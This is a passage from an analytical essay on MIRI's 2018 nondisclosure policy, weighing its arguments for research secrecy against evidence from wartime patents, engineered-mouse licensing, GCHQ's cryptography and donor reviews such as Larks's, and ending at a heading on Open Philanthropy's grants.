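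However, Grothendieck was describing independence from other people's opinions, and someone can have that and still publish. MIRI had itself been encouraging its researchers to worry less, when they wrote for the public, about pleasing a wide audience or making their ideas easy to defend, which protects their attention without hiding anything. Grothendieck's isolation also led him to repeat existing work, since much of what he worked out in those years was a theory of integration that Henri Lebesgue had published more than forty years earlier. And we hear about the solitary scientists who succeeded, while nobody has counted those who worked alone on a mistaken idea because there was no one to correct them.

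Pace thought that keeping research closed by default was a very bad strategy for outreach and for building a field of alignment research. He still supported the policy because MIRI had said openly that it was concentrating on research progress and leaving those aims to others.

### Half-formed results

Soares's third claim is about the effort of explaining MIRI's research to others. He found that most people in the field were puzzled when MIRI got excited about something like logical induction, and he says that not sharing would feel like a much greater loss if they were as worried by the same confusions as MIRI was. He also complains that no AI venue will take a paper whose message is that its writers were confused about something and are now slightly less so. The new understanding usually sounds obvious once stated. He apologises that, as a result, his academic papers do not explain well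 what he had been confused about.

This is a good reason to write fewer academic papers, but MIRI had other ways to publish. It had just posted *Embedded Agency* on its own website, explaining informally what its researchers were confused about. Rough notes would have taken even less work, as a commenter on Bensinger's post suggested. They might have misled people, since readers had often misunderstood MIRI's finished papers, but the format Soares was complaining about had caused some of those misunderstandings.

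The historical examples in the announcement don't help Soares much here. He writes that Faraday had no need to promote his journal and could wait until somebody distilled it. But Maxwell, who was forty years younger and not a member of Faraday's laboratory, could do the distilling only because Faraday had published his research. Under a policy like MIRI's, Faraday would have needed someone on his own staff to do it. Soares also mentions Archimedes, who could do useful work in calculus long before it became a formal subject. But the treatise in which Archimedes explained his method was lost until 1906, so later mathematicians invented calculus without it, as they would have if he had kept it secret.

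Writing up research also helps the writer. Soares says that writing the logical induction paper left its authors less confused about the subject than when they started. If so, the writing was part of the research, and the time spent on it was not simply taken from having ideas. MIRI's staff could have kept writing for each other, but colleagues tend not to ask about assumptions they share, whereas a stranger would. For example, John Maxwell, an outsider responding to the public announcement, complained about MIRI's use of the word "optimization".

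Soares conceded that the policy would also make it harder to collaborate with outsiders working on the same confusions. He called this "a real cost" and invited those people to get in touch or apply for a job. He did not estimate the size of this loss or of the gains from focus, so it is unclear how he concluded that the gains were larger.

### Wartime patents and engineered mice

There is better evidence on how secrecy hinders other researchers. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studied the patent applications, about 11,200 in all, that the American patent office ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War, in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The orders also delayed the patents themselves. The office lifted most of the remaining orders on November 30, 1945, so an inventor who had applied in 1940 might have kept silent for five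 years, and one who applied in mid-1945 for only a few months.

Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, which would bias a simple comparison with other patents. Gross therefore looked at whether the gap between secret patents and others in the same field and year changed with the length of secrecy. He measured follow-on work by counting citations from later patents. Among inventors and firms without wartime government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, which had been secret for longer. The citations that the older patents lacked were mostly from patents filed three or four years after the original, and the difference then faded. Gross concludes that long secrecy led to the loss of a generation of follow-on work, but that inventors did not permanently forget the ideas.

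Firms' citations of their own earlier patents did not follow this pattern, so the loss fell on other people. But Gross also estimates that a firm whose wartime applications in a field had all become secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than one with hardly any secret applications, after allowing for differences between firms. The effect was larger for small firms. It probably had more to do with money than with concentration, since a secrecy order generally prevented a firm from selling its invention.

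Secrecy orders kept information from the public. Gross traced 1,143 technical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. Terms from secret patents did not become noticeably more common in other patents and in books until 1945. Citations are an imperfect measure of follow-on work, because patents did not print them until 1947 and patent examiners, who were not necessarily building on the earlier work, added most of them. Gross got similar results when he used the new terms instead of citations.

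*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) studied a change in the opposite direction. Biologists engineer mice with particular genes added or switched off to study diseases. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of making these mice, Cre-lox and Onco, and placed strict conditions on academics who wanted to use the mice, including claims on discoveries they might make later. In 1998 and 1999 the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, reached agreements with DuPont that removed these conditions for academics.

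Murray and colleagues compared 130 papers that had each introduced a mouse covered by the agreements with 2,041 papers on other research mice. From about two years after the agreements, the affected papers received an estimated 30% more citations a year than they would have had otherwise. Most of the increase came from people who had not worked with those mice before. Citations by senior authors new to the mice rose by 38%, while the 13% rise among earlier users could have been due to chance. The citing papers also covered more new topics.

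The estimate depends on whether the affected papers are allowed their own trend. If they are, the immediate increase is about 15%, and it grows by about 5% a year, according to *Économie de la science*, Aghion's (2016) lecture slides on the study. In the final version of the study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) also report that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, so openness does not seem to have discouraged the people who made the original tools.

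Both studies are about what outsiders lose, which Soares said did not worry him much. Neither tested whether secrecy helps the people keeping the secret think better. The mouse study is also about access to a laboratory animal already described in print, not about withholding the description. The slow uptake of logical induction suggests that MIRI's work had far fewer potential readers than a patent on radar or a paper on a mouse with cancer.

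But the findings are relevant to how Soares judged the loss. He based his view on conversations with people who had already read MIRI's papers, and in the mouse study most of the gain came from people who had shown no previous interest. MIRI couldn't have consulted such people because it had no way of knowing who they were. Soares also wrote that "haste is essential" in alignment research, and a gap of three or four years in other people's work is a heavy loss for anyone who believes that.

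### What each argument would allow MIRI to hide

A donor or another researcher might accept some of these arguments and still ask how much secrecy they justify. The hazard argument, which rests on the danger that alignment insights could speed up capabilities, has a different scope from the arguments about concentration:

| Reason for secrecy | What MIRI could withhold | From whom | For how long |
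|---|---|---|---|
| Publication could be dangerous | Technical content | People who might use it to build more capable AI, or might pass it on | Until release seems safe, which may be never |
| Researchers censor themselves | Ideas nobody has assessed yet | People who might spread them | Until someone has assessed them |
| An audience uses up attention | Drafts, discussions and daily work | Anyone whose opinion the researchers would worry about, including donors | Until the researchers have worked out the idea |
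| Explaining half-formed ideas is costly | Explanations that nobody has written | Anyone who would need them | Until the ideas are clear enough to explain cheaply |

The last of these is hardly an argument for secrecy. It is a reason for MIRI not to write things up for outsiders, but it doesn't justify refusing a competent person who asks to read the notes as they are and is willing to struggle with them. Soares partly accepts this, since he was willing to share work with a suitable project before it was fully distilled.

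All three arguments about concentration are much weaker once work matures or ends. A researcher who has abandoned a project no longer needs protection from an audience. Writing up a failed project still takes time, so MIRI could reasonably produce only a short account. It would need the hazard argument to justify continuing to withhold the technical content.

The comparison with stealth startups also gives MIRI no reason to withhold its research from every donor. Soares mentions that founders found it useful to avoid outside investors' money as well as to work in stealth. But most startups that hide a product from competitors and journalists do show it to the people who fund it, and donors are MIRI's nearest equivalent to investors.

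Suppose MIRI had let in a confidential reviewer, an outsider who reads unpublished work under a promise of secrecy and gives others a verdict on it. The hazard argument would rule out some reviewers, such as a researcher at a company racing to build advanced AI. But MIRI was planning to hire about ten research staff, each of whom would learn a good deal about the work and might later leave, so one more careful reader would have added little to the risk. Review need not bring back self-censorship either, if the reviewer reads only what the staff have already discussed among themselves and nobody fears that the reviewer will spread it. The attention argument conflicts most with review, because a reviewer is an audience. But Soares thought the effect on concentration was minor on its own, and a visit once a year is very different from constant observation.

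MIRI could reply that even a yearly review takes time from a small staff. If ten researchers each spent two days on it, they would use 20 of their roughly 2,400 working days a year, or under 1%. This excludes the weeks beforehand when they might be thinking about how to present their work, a kind of distraction that Soares argued is easy to underestimate. Even so, a review would probably take much less time and attention than writing for the public.

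A more serious difficulty is that few people could have followed the work. Readers had misunderstood even the published papers, and Soares says that anyone who wasn't excited by logical inductors or functional decision theory (MIRI's account of how an agent should choose) would probably not be excited by the new research. The reviewers who understood the work best would probably be friends of MIRI who already shared its outlook, while a sceptic might reject good work because it did not look like ordinary machine learning. This limits how much anyone should trust a single verdict, but even a reviewer who was unsure whether the programme would ever help with alignment could report whether the staff had done what they set out to do that year.

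More simply, MIRI could also have named milestones in advance and reported whether it met them. Soares writes that many people at MIRI had "long-term models of what sorts of short-term feats indicate progress", so they had some idea of what they expected to achieve. Soares did report one result this way, when he wrote that he had solved the original tiling agents problem but did not give the solution.

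MIRI's best answer is that the name of a milestone can give away the idea. In 1940, an announcement that American physicists had found a cheap and plentiful moderator would have given German physicists a reason to look at graphite again, even without measurements. The danger may be greater in research like MIRI's if, as Soares believes, "precisely naming a problem is half the battle". A milestone specific enough for outsiders to check might reveal much of the insight, and making it vague enough to be safe might make it impossible to fail.

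But this objection depends on the milestone. Tiling agents was already a public problem, so naming it revealed nothing, and MIRI could have chosen other goals from its published agenda. MIRI could have recorded a sensitive milestone privately and later told donors only whether it had met it. Outsiders would have had to trust that the goal was demanding. A report of failure would have required less trust, because an organisation that depends on donations has little reason to invent one.

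## What counts as progress, and what silence tells an outsider

MIRI gave donors and other researchers a little information about its private research. It published forecasts of its own progress, graded itself against them, and described in general terms how the private work was going. How much a reader could learn from this depends partly on the kind of research, because deconfusion research is hard to judge even when all of it is public.

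### Why a clarified idea can look like nothing much

Soares's example of progress comes from the debate about AI risk. In 1998, he writes, conversations about the risks of very intelligent machines often went in circles. People who later became serious thinkers on the subject would say that the economy was already superintelligent, or that "we could just unplug it". By 2018 a fourteen-year-old could skip those arguments by reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Soares thinks machine-learning scientists began to take the risk seriously only after the main people warning about it had clarified their own ideas.

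But a teenager who reads the book sees only the clear version. Mathematicians can show that a theorem was hard by pointing to the people who tried to prove it and failed. Nobody keeps a similar record of muddled conversations, and readers who never shared the confusion have little reason to be impressed that it was cleared up. An idea can also sound obvious because it was always obvious. People still defend some of the remarks that Soares lists as confused, such as the suggestion that intelligence is an incoherent concept, and they would say that MIRI had taken a side in an argument rather than made a discovery.

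Even with money and expert help, Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work "especially difficult to evaluate". It set up a fairly extensive review of five of MIRI's best papers and results from 2015 and 2016, all on agent foundations. MIRI sought the same kind of understanding in its new research and had few demonstrations to support it, so outsiders would probably have found the research hard to grade even if Soares had published all of it.

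### Results, milestones, forecasts and self-reports

A finished result is the best evidence of progress, because other people can check it without trusting whoever produced it. Anyone with the training can follow the proofs in "Logical Induction". But outsiders had only Soares's word that he had solved the original tiling agents problem, and MIRI's review of 2018 still called the paper forthcoming. The same review cited a public proof by the MIRI researcher Sam Eisenstat, which solved a version of the problem for agents that use logical induction. MIRI still rated its public progress in that area as limited.

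A milestone is an advance statement of what a group means to achieve by a certain date. In an online question session in 2015, Soares named five open problems and said he would be thrilled if MIRI made serious progress on any of them within five years. Garrabrant produced logical induction the following year, and Soares counted it as serious progress on at least two. Outsiders could dispute his count because the problems and the paper were both public. MIRI also set itself a milestone of hiring about ten new research staff, and by December 2019 it reported eight, with a ninth due to start in February. Outsiders could easily check this, but it only measured the size of the team.

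A forecast is vaguer because the forecaster says how much progress to expect but not what it will consist of. Readers learn something about the forecaster's judgement once somebody compares the forecast with what happened.

A self-report, an organisation's own statement about how its research is going, reveals the least about the research and is the hardest to check. Its writers can be honest and still be wrong. MIRI published no milestones or forecasts for its 2017 research directions, so outsiders had to rely on self-reports.

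### MIRI's forecasts of its own progress

The forecasts began as private notes. In 2016 Soares wrote down how much progress he thought MIRI had made in 2015 compared with what he had expected, and MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) published the comparison that July. He also made predictions for 2016, which MIRI published in August, and he promised to publish the next ones early. He recorded his 2017 predictions on March 21 of that year, and they appeared on April 30.

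The scale ran from 1 to 5, for limited, weak-to-modest, modest, modest-to-strong and sizable progress. MIRI explained that the score for an area depended on its largest technical result, so ten modest results in a year would earn the same 3 as one. Most of the areas came from the agent foundations agenda:

- Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction: how to reason about unproved mathematics, and about a world that contains the reasoner.
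- Decision theory: how an agent should weigh its possible actions.
- Vingean reflection: how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself.
- Error tolerance: how to build systems that people can still correct after making a mistake in the design.
- Value specification: how to give a system the right goals.

MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) collects the forecasts and the scores MIRI later gave itself. In each pair below, the forecast comes first and the score second:

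| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 |
| Error tolerance | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| Value specification | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 |

Eight of the fifteen forecasts matched the later score, four were too low and three were too high. The largest errors were in Vingean reflection. According to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), the last big step there had perhaps come in late 2012, and MIRI had planned to give the problem less attention until it had better tools. Logical induction then solved several of the outstanding puzzles. MIRI had also planned to put more effort into error tolerance and value specification, but it made less progress on them than it expected, which it attributed partly to the time its staff had spent writing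 up results and research proposals.

MIRI's forecasts missed by a total of 14 points over the three years. Guessing 3 every time would have missed by 17. For 2016 and 2017 alone, MIRI missed by 10 points, and copying the previous year's score would have missed by 7. The comparison is crude, because MIRI did not design the scale for adding up and fifteen forecasts are too few to prove much. But Soares knew the research as well as anyone and did about as well as these mechanical rules, which suggests the forecasts were hard to make. MIRI itself had warned that progress in basic research is difficult to predict. His record is worth remembering when he later describes the prospects of research that nobody outside could see.

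The scores also came from inside MIRI, from Soares and Garrabrant. Readers could check their grading to some extent, because the annual reviews listed the papers behind each score, along with some failures. The 2015 review records that Garrabrant proposed a conjecture about counterfactual reasoning and that Eisenstat disproved both versions of it. It also says that MIRI's lack of progress on corrigibility might mean the problem was harder than MIRI had thought. An outside grader might still have been less generous. The review that gave logical uncertainty the top score for 2016 also reported that Open Philanthropy's assessments of MIRI's work were "generally quite critical". MIRI had been considering since 2015 whether to ask independent researchers for public feedback on its early results, but the 2016 review still listed this as an outstanding goal.

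MIRI's forecasts covered less and less of its work. In 2017 Soares predicted only the public-facing research, and he expected fewer new results there partly because of how MIRI was dividing its researchers' time. The 2018 forecasts included research MIRI had not yet written up but left out anything it did not expect to make public soon. So MIRI never published a forecast for the new directions, which excited its leaders most.

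Garrabrant took over the forecasting for 2018 and regrouped the research areas into his four problems and a category for everything else. This made the earlier forecasts look more accurate than they were. Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification now mostly fell under robust delegation, so their 2016 forecasting errors partly cancelled out, leaving a forecast of 3 and a score of 4. MIRI pointed this out and also published the figures for the old categories.

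Garrabrant predicted modest progress in decision theory and in embedded world-models, the new name for logical uncertainty and naturalized induction. He predicted a score of 2 in the other three areas. In its review of the year, MIRI gave decision theory 2, embedded world-models 1 and robust delegation 1. Subsystem alignment and the catch-all category each got 2, as he had predicted. But these scores counted only published work, and MIRI had kept more private than Garrabrant expected, so a reader could not tell whether MIRI had made less progress than he predicted or had disclosed less of it.

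MIRI warned that the scores were not a good proxy for its overall progress. It then said it would register no predictions for 2019 because it was hard to predict what it would disclose. The forecasts therefore ended with the first annual review after the nondisclosure policy. But that difficulty arises only if the forecasts are limited to published work. Garrabrant could have predicted a number for all of MIRI's research and scored it at the end of the year without describing any of the work, since a score of 3 for decision theory does not help anyone build a more capable AI. Anyone who distrusted that number could have asked MIRI to seal a detailed forecast and open it years later.

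### What MIRI said about the 2017 directions

In the November 2018 announcement, Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and that some of his colleagues hoped it might eventually help with every basic problem in alignment. His reasons were that the research had so far kept opening up new lines of inquiry that felt exciting, and that useful connections had appeared between strands that at first looked unrelated. Such connections are a reasonable sign of progress in mathematics. New lines of inquiry are weaker evidence, because a problem that nobody can solve also tends to produce further questions.

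MIRI's review of 2018 described progress on the new directions as "steady and significant, in line with our high expectations". In the same sentence, it said the work was going significantly slower than MIRI would like, partly because of the usual difficulties of software development.

In December 2019 MIRI quoted Soares as saying that the year's progress had been slower than expected, but that he had "a sense of steady progress" and felt a little less confused each week. He described researchers staring at a difficulty for hours, realising that they had been thinking about something wrongly, and coming away understanding it better. They might notice, for instance, that order theory (the mathematics of relations such as "less than" or "contained in") was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He admitted that this was extremely abstract. He was disappointed that clearing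 up his own confusion had taken so much time, but he expected exciting results on central alignment problems "reasonably soon".

That expectation was the closest MIRI came to publishing a forecast for the new directions, but it gave no date and didn't describe the results. Soares also wrote that years often pass between sizeable results in this kind of research, so a reader could not have concluded from a quiet 2020 that he was wrong. Feeling less confused is just as hard to interpret, because people can feel that way when they have come to understand something or when they have grown used to their own vocabulary.

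In December 2020 MIRI published Soares's admission that the project had "largely failed" (MIRI, 2020). He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep focusing on it. This was partly because he had come to believe that it was moving too slowly to be finished before somebody built AGI. He was unsure whether it had failed because of MIRI's execution, the inherent difficulty of the domain, or flaws in the underlying theory.

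Other researchers would draw different lessons from each of these causes. If MIRI carried out a good idea badly, another group could try again with better engineers. If the domain was too hard, that should discourage anyone planning to replace gradient descent from scratch, even with a different theory. If the theory was wrong, the staff members whom MIRI still allowed to try to rescue the project were probably wasting their time. Soares had worked on the project for years and could not say which cause was responsible, and readers who knew only its general themes had no basis for judging.

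In its announcement, MIRI mentions no failed experiment and no proof that the approach could not work. Its leaders had become less hopeful, and they ended the programme on the same private judgement that had supported the optimistic reports. Still, MIRI reported that progress in 2018 was slower than it would like but in line with its expectations, and that progress in 2019 was slower than expected. A donor who compared the two reports could have guessed that something was wrong a year before the announcement.

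### How much silence should change an outsider's mind

MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* records that some donors said they lacked the data to compare MIRI with other places to give. These donors had to decide what to make of another year without results. A donor can use probability theory to do this if they are willing to put rough numbers on their opinions.

Suppose a donor starts the year thinking that a research group is succeeding with probability 0.3, stalled with probability 0.5, or idle or deceiving itself with probability 0.2. The group then publishes nothing all year. The donor thinks the chance of such a silent year was 0.2 if the group is succeeding, 0.7 if it is stalled, and 0.9 if it is idle or self-deceived. To apply Bayes' rule, the donor multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance of silence, which gives 0.06, 0.35 and 0.18, for a total of 0.59. The new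 probability that the group is succeeding is 0.06 divided by 0.59, or about 0.10, roughly a third of what it was.

If a nondisclosure policy means the group would publish nothing whatever happened, silence is equally likely in all three states, and the probability of success stays at 0.3. The table applies the same method to other things the donor might observe. All the figures are invented.

| What the donor observes | Chance if succeeding | Chance if stalled | Chance if idle or self-deceived | New probability of success |
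|---|---|---|---|---|
| A silent year, with no policy of secrecy | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| A silent year, under a rule with no exceptions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| A silent year, under a rule with a few exceptions | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| A report of steady progress | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.38 |
| An admission of failure | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

A report of steady progress helps only a little, because groups in all three states might issue one. A group that is deceiving itself is more likely to issue one than a group that knows it is stalled. A second report adds less than the first. If the two were independent, the probability would rise again to about 0.46, but Soares supplied the optimism in both 2018 and 2019, and whatever made him hopeful in one year probably still affected him in the next. An admission of failure is much more informative, because a successful group would almost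 never make one.

MIRI's rule had exceptions, so a group with important successes would probably release something eventually. Under such a rule, one silent year is very weak evidence against success, but several are stronger evidence. In this example, three silent years lower the donor's probability of success from 0.30 to about 0.22.

The adoption of the policy is itself evidence for the donor. A group that believed in its ideas might well choose secrecy to speed up its research, but a group with little to show has an additional reason to choose it. If groups that are stalled, idle or self-deceived are twice as likely as successful ones to adopt such a policy, its adoption lowers the probability of success from 0.30 to about 0.18 before any silent year begins. A donor who thinks MIRI would have made the same choice however its research was going should not adjust at all. MIRI had kept the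 new work private from the start, before it could have known how that work would turn out, which makes it less likely that it introduced secrecy to cover up a disappointment.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ kept a major success secret for more than twenty years. Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and governments spent a great deal on distributing keys safely. James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, wondered whether this was necessary. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, traces his inspiration to a wartime idea from Bell Telephone Laboratories, in which the person receiving a call adds noise to the line and then subtracts it. An eavesdropper hears only the noise, and the caller needs no key because the receiver both adds and removes it.

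In January 1970 Ellis wrote a secret paper showing that something similar was possible in principle for written messages. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The receiver multiplies two prime numbers, such as 3 and 5, and makes the product, 15, public. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the fifteenth power, divides by 15 and keeps the remainder, which is 8. Because the receiver knows the primes, they can work out that cubing 8 and again keeping the remainder after dividing by 15 gives back the 2. Anyone can split 15 into its factors, but nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

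In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published essentially the same method in America in 1976. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described a more general form of Cocks's method, now known as RSA. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* confirms that Diffie and Hellman did not know about the earlier work, which GCHQ disclosed only in 1997.

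An outsider in 1975 could not have known whether GCHQ had discovered public-key cryptography, because the agency would have been silent either way. Its silence hid a real success, and MIRI's supporters could hope that MIRI's did too. When GCHQ released the first of its papers in December 1997, other cryptographers could check them, and Schneier reports that experts thought the claims valid. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie was about to say publicly that he accepted the claim of parallel invention. Schneier also mentions that America's National Security Agency had sometimes claimed to have developed public-key cryptography before learning of it from the British or the press. The NSA had released nothing to support this, and Schneier wrote in 1998 that nobody knew whether it was true. Soares's solution to the tiling agents problem was also unpublished,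 so outsiders could not check it.

We can't infer from the GCHQ case how often silence hides success. We know about it because the work succeeded and the agency eventually chose to release it, while secret projects that fail are rarely announced. The case is also a weak argument for secrecy, because outsiders found and published the same ideas within a few years. GCHQ gained only a short lead, and the rest of the world built on the American papers.

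GCHQ may not have understood what it had discovered. Schneier argues that its mathematicians did not see their method as a solution to the problem of distributing keys, and that digital signatures, which show who wrote a message, never occurred to them. Soldiers mostly communicate with people in their own chain of command, so they rarely need to exchange secrets with strangers. Hannigan (2016), then the director of GCHQ, disagrees about the keys in *Front doors and strong locks*, saying that the cost of distributing them led Ellis to look for an alternative. Both could be partly right, since Ellis may have seen a use for the idea that the agency did not pursue. In any case, outsiders brought public-key cryptography into commerce and everyday communication. A private group can therefore underrate its own work as well as overrate it, and an outsider cannot detect either error from the group's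 self-report.

Hannigan admitted that GCHQ had not been "instinctively keen to share" its work with academics, and said that this had changed as encryption became more important to everyone. He gave the example of an unsuccessful protocol meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. GCHQ's information security arm had released details of it to help other cryptographers understand how complicated the problem was. By contrast, when MIRI gave up on its 2017 directions, it offered three possible explanations but no technical account that would have let other researchers choose between them.

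## What funders relied on in place of results

People who pay for research had trouble judging it long before MIRI existed. In *The Historical Origins of 'Open Science'* (2008), the economic historian Paul David asks why European scholars, who had often kept their knowledge of nature secret, began to publish it in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Much of his answer concerns their patrons, who were princes and nobles. Patrons kept scholars at court partly for their practical skills and partly for prestige, and risked looking foolish if one turned out to be a charlatan. As the study of nature became more mathematical, few patrons could tell which scholars were good, so they came to rely on the opinions of other scholars, who could judge only the work they had seen.

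In 1610, for example, Galileo announced that four moons circled Jupiter and named them after the Medici, who ruled Florence. The Medici could look through his telescope, but they could not have told from that whether the specks of light were moons. Johannes Kepler, the leading astronomer of the time, supported the claim in print, and Jesuit astronomers in Rome later confirmed it with their own telescopes.

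A foundation can send a proposal to academic reviewers. MIRI's donors could not do this for most of its new research after 2018, because the reviewers would have had nothing to read. The donors had to use other grounds to decide whether to give.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman has a useful list of what those reasons could be. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), he imagines a novice who hears two experts disagree and does not know enough to settle the matter. The novice can still look at five things:

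- **Arguments.** What does each expert say for their own view and against the other's? A novice who can't follow the details may still notice that one expert answers objections and the other avoids them.
- **Agreement.** Which side do other experts in the subject take?
- **Appraisal.** What do people who are able to assess the experts think of them? Degrees, prizes and jobs count here, because somebody had to award them.
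- **Interests and biases.** Does either expert stand to gain from being believed?
- **Track record.** How often was each expert right about things that the novice can now check? Someone who knows no astronomy can't check the calculation behind a predicted eclipse, but can look at the sky on the day.

Goldman thinks track record may be the novice's best evidence. A donor comparing MIRI with other places to give was in roughly the novice's position, as were many AI researchers, since few of them knew agent foundations well.

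Under the nondisclosure policy, donors could still read why MIRI wanted to replace gradient descent, but not why its researchers thought a particular private idea would work. Donors also could not rely on the agreement of outside experts, who had not seen the results. People could still appraise MIRI, but only from older work or conversations with its staff. Donors could see MIRI's interests as clearly as before, and these mattered more once MIRI's own statements were the main source of news about the research. MIRI's track record stopped growing, so by 2020 it mostly showed what MIRI had been able to do several years earlier.

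### How arguments help when the work is public

Much of MIRI's work on decision theory was public, and academics had criticised it. Donors lacked this kind of outside criticism for MIRI's unpublished research. In Shlegeris's online question session in November 2019, someone quoted the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, who had said on a podcast that the theories MIRI favoured had not been written up as precisely and rigorously as the standard ones. The questioner was troubled that academic experts were sceptical.

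Shlegeris replied that he had read critiques by the philosophers William MacAskill and Wolfgang Schwarz and was unpersuaded. He admitted that it is always tricky to disagree with the most obvious class of experts, but said he felt better about it when he understood their arguments and could point to particular mistakes. He also passed on a suggestion from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that the two sides were mostly answering different questions.

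One commenter joined the argument with a version of one of MacAskill's cases, in which a being predicts your choices and errs only once in a trillion times. It puts a million dollars in a transparent box if it predicts you will open it, and a bomb if it predicts you won't. You walk in and see the bomb. On the kind of theory MIRI favours, you should open the box and die. The commenter found this deeply irrational. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, answered that people disposed to open the box do much better overall, because they nearly always find the million.

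A donor with no training in philosophy could read this exchange and form a view of who argued well. Goldman would count that as weak evidence, since a skilled debater can defend a bad position. Nobody could have held a similar debate about MIRI's alternative to gradient descent.

Shlegeris's own method was to understand the critics and find their mistakes. He could not offer it to donors because it requires the relevant knowledge and something to read.

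### Larks's dilemma

The most persistent outside attempt to judge MIRI came from Larks, a reviewer on an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Every December he compared the output of AI safety organisations with their budgets, reading the papers himself and relying mainly on public information. In *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, he likens this to the work of a securities analyst.

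The nondisclosure policy was a month old when he wrote his review of 2018, and he found it "very awkward to deal with". If donors fund anyone who says "trust me, it's very important and has to be secret", charlatans will take advantage of them. If donors refuse, they give researchers a reason to reveal dangerous findings to get funding. He also wondered whether it was wise to tell people that someone else was doing secret research.

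He thought MIRI could have good reasons for its silence. The subject might be full of dangerous ideas, which researchers who had to publish might prudently avoid. If secret work was necessary, somebody would have to do it, and he could not think of anyone clearly better placed than MIRI. But he also listed embarrassing explanations. MIRI might have failed to produce anything publishable, its staff might enjoy fooling themselves that they had exciting secrets, or they might be doing something bad and not want to get caught.

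In 2019 Larks added that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, so they probably believed the work was important. This makes fraud or idleness less likely, but it is poor evidence against self-deception because, as he pointed out, talented and reclusive teams have spent years on pointless projects.

He considered two solutions. One was to have the research done by impeccably moral people whose moral code the donors understood and trusted. He did not think MIRI met this standard, and he doubted that many other organisations did. Even if MIRI had met it, this would have protected donors only from being cheated, since an honest researcher can be just as wrong as a dishonest one about whether an idea will work.

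His other proposal was for major donors to become insiders who read the secret work and tell smaller donors whether it deserves support. Competent insiders who were willing to say no could catch mistakes as well as fraud. He knew of no such arrangement at MIRI. He also hoped that MIRI's employees might leak evidence of wrongdoing without leaking anything hazardous, but employees who mistakenly believed in the research would see no wrongdoing to report.

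The risk that donors will push an organisation into dangerous disclosure depends on how much money is at stake. A donor who gives a few thousand dollars to an organisation that spends millions cannot push it into publishing anything. The pressure becomes real when many donors follow the same rule, so a reviewer with many readers has to consider it. Requiring a record of good published work makes it harder for charlatans to get funding, because they would have to do good work first. MIRI had such a record when it adopted its nondisclosure policy, but a new group would not. Donors who required one would therefore never fund secret research by newcomers, even if the newcomers had found something important.

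### What Larks decided

Larks had given to MIRI for many years, because he thought its work was groundbreaking and that nobody else would have done it. In 2018 he stopped. He wrote that he could not "in good faith" donate, given the lack of disclosure, and he also mentioned MIRI's large budget and reserves. He gave instead to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which published a great deal, and to the much smaller Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. The figures and verdicts from his four reviews after the announcement show how little his refusal affected MIRI's finances:

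| Year | MIRI's spending | MIRI's reserves at the time of the review | Verdict on giving to MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $3.75 million | About 1.5 years of spending | No, because of the lack of disclosure |
| 2019 | $6.0 million | $9.35 million, or 1.4 years | Hard to donate in good faith, for the same reason |
| 2020 | $7.5 million | $13.4 million, or 2.1 years | Good people and a good track record, but no tangible evidence for many years |
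| 2021 | About $7.5 million | $30 million, or about 5 years | Gave elsewhere |

He encoded his final decisions with a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places through the alphabet, so that readers could make up their own minds first. In his 2021 conclusion he said, without singling out MIRI, that many of the organisations doing the best research either had enough money or disclosed too little for anyone to evaluate them.

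That year he gave to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to people working on existential risk. He thought its public disclosure had been weak but its private disclosure to him adequate. So he did not insist on publication, as long as he could see enough himself. MIRI's staff had been generous with their time but had not shown him the research.

His verdict on MIRI deserves some weight because it went against his likely bias. He had been a summer fellow there when it was still called the Singularity Institute, and he continued to praise the little it released. By 2021 he had many conflicts of interest, some of which he was not free to disclose, and he told readers to assume he might be biased about any organisation he reviewed. Donors who relied on him because they couldn't see MIRI's research therefore didn't know all the interests that might affect his judgment.

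A year after MIRI admitted that the 2017 research directions had largely failed, Larks wrote that this had not changed his opinion much, since he had never given MIRI much credit for the secret programme. That was consistent, but by the same method he would have given the programme equally little credit if it had been going well.

He also thought that donors who know an organisation closely should fund it while it is new, and that others can take over once it has results they can check. Companies move from private investors to the stock market in a similar way. MIRI did the reverse in 2018, when it was eighteen years old and had published for years, by adopting a nondisclosure policy that made it as hard to assess as a new organisation.

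### Open Philanthropy's grants

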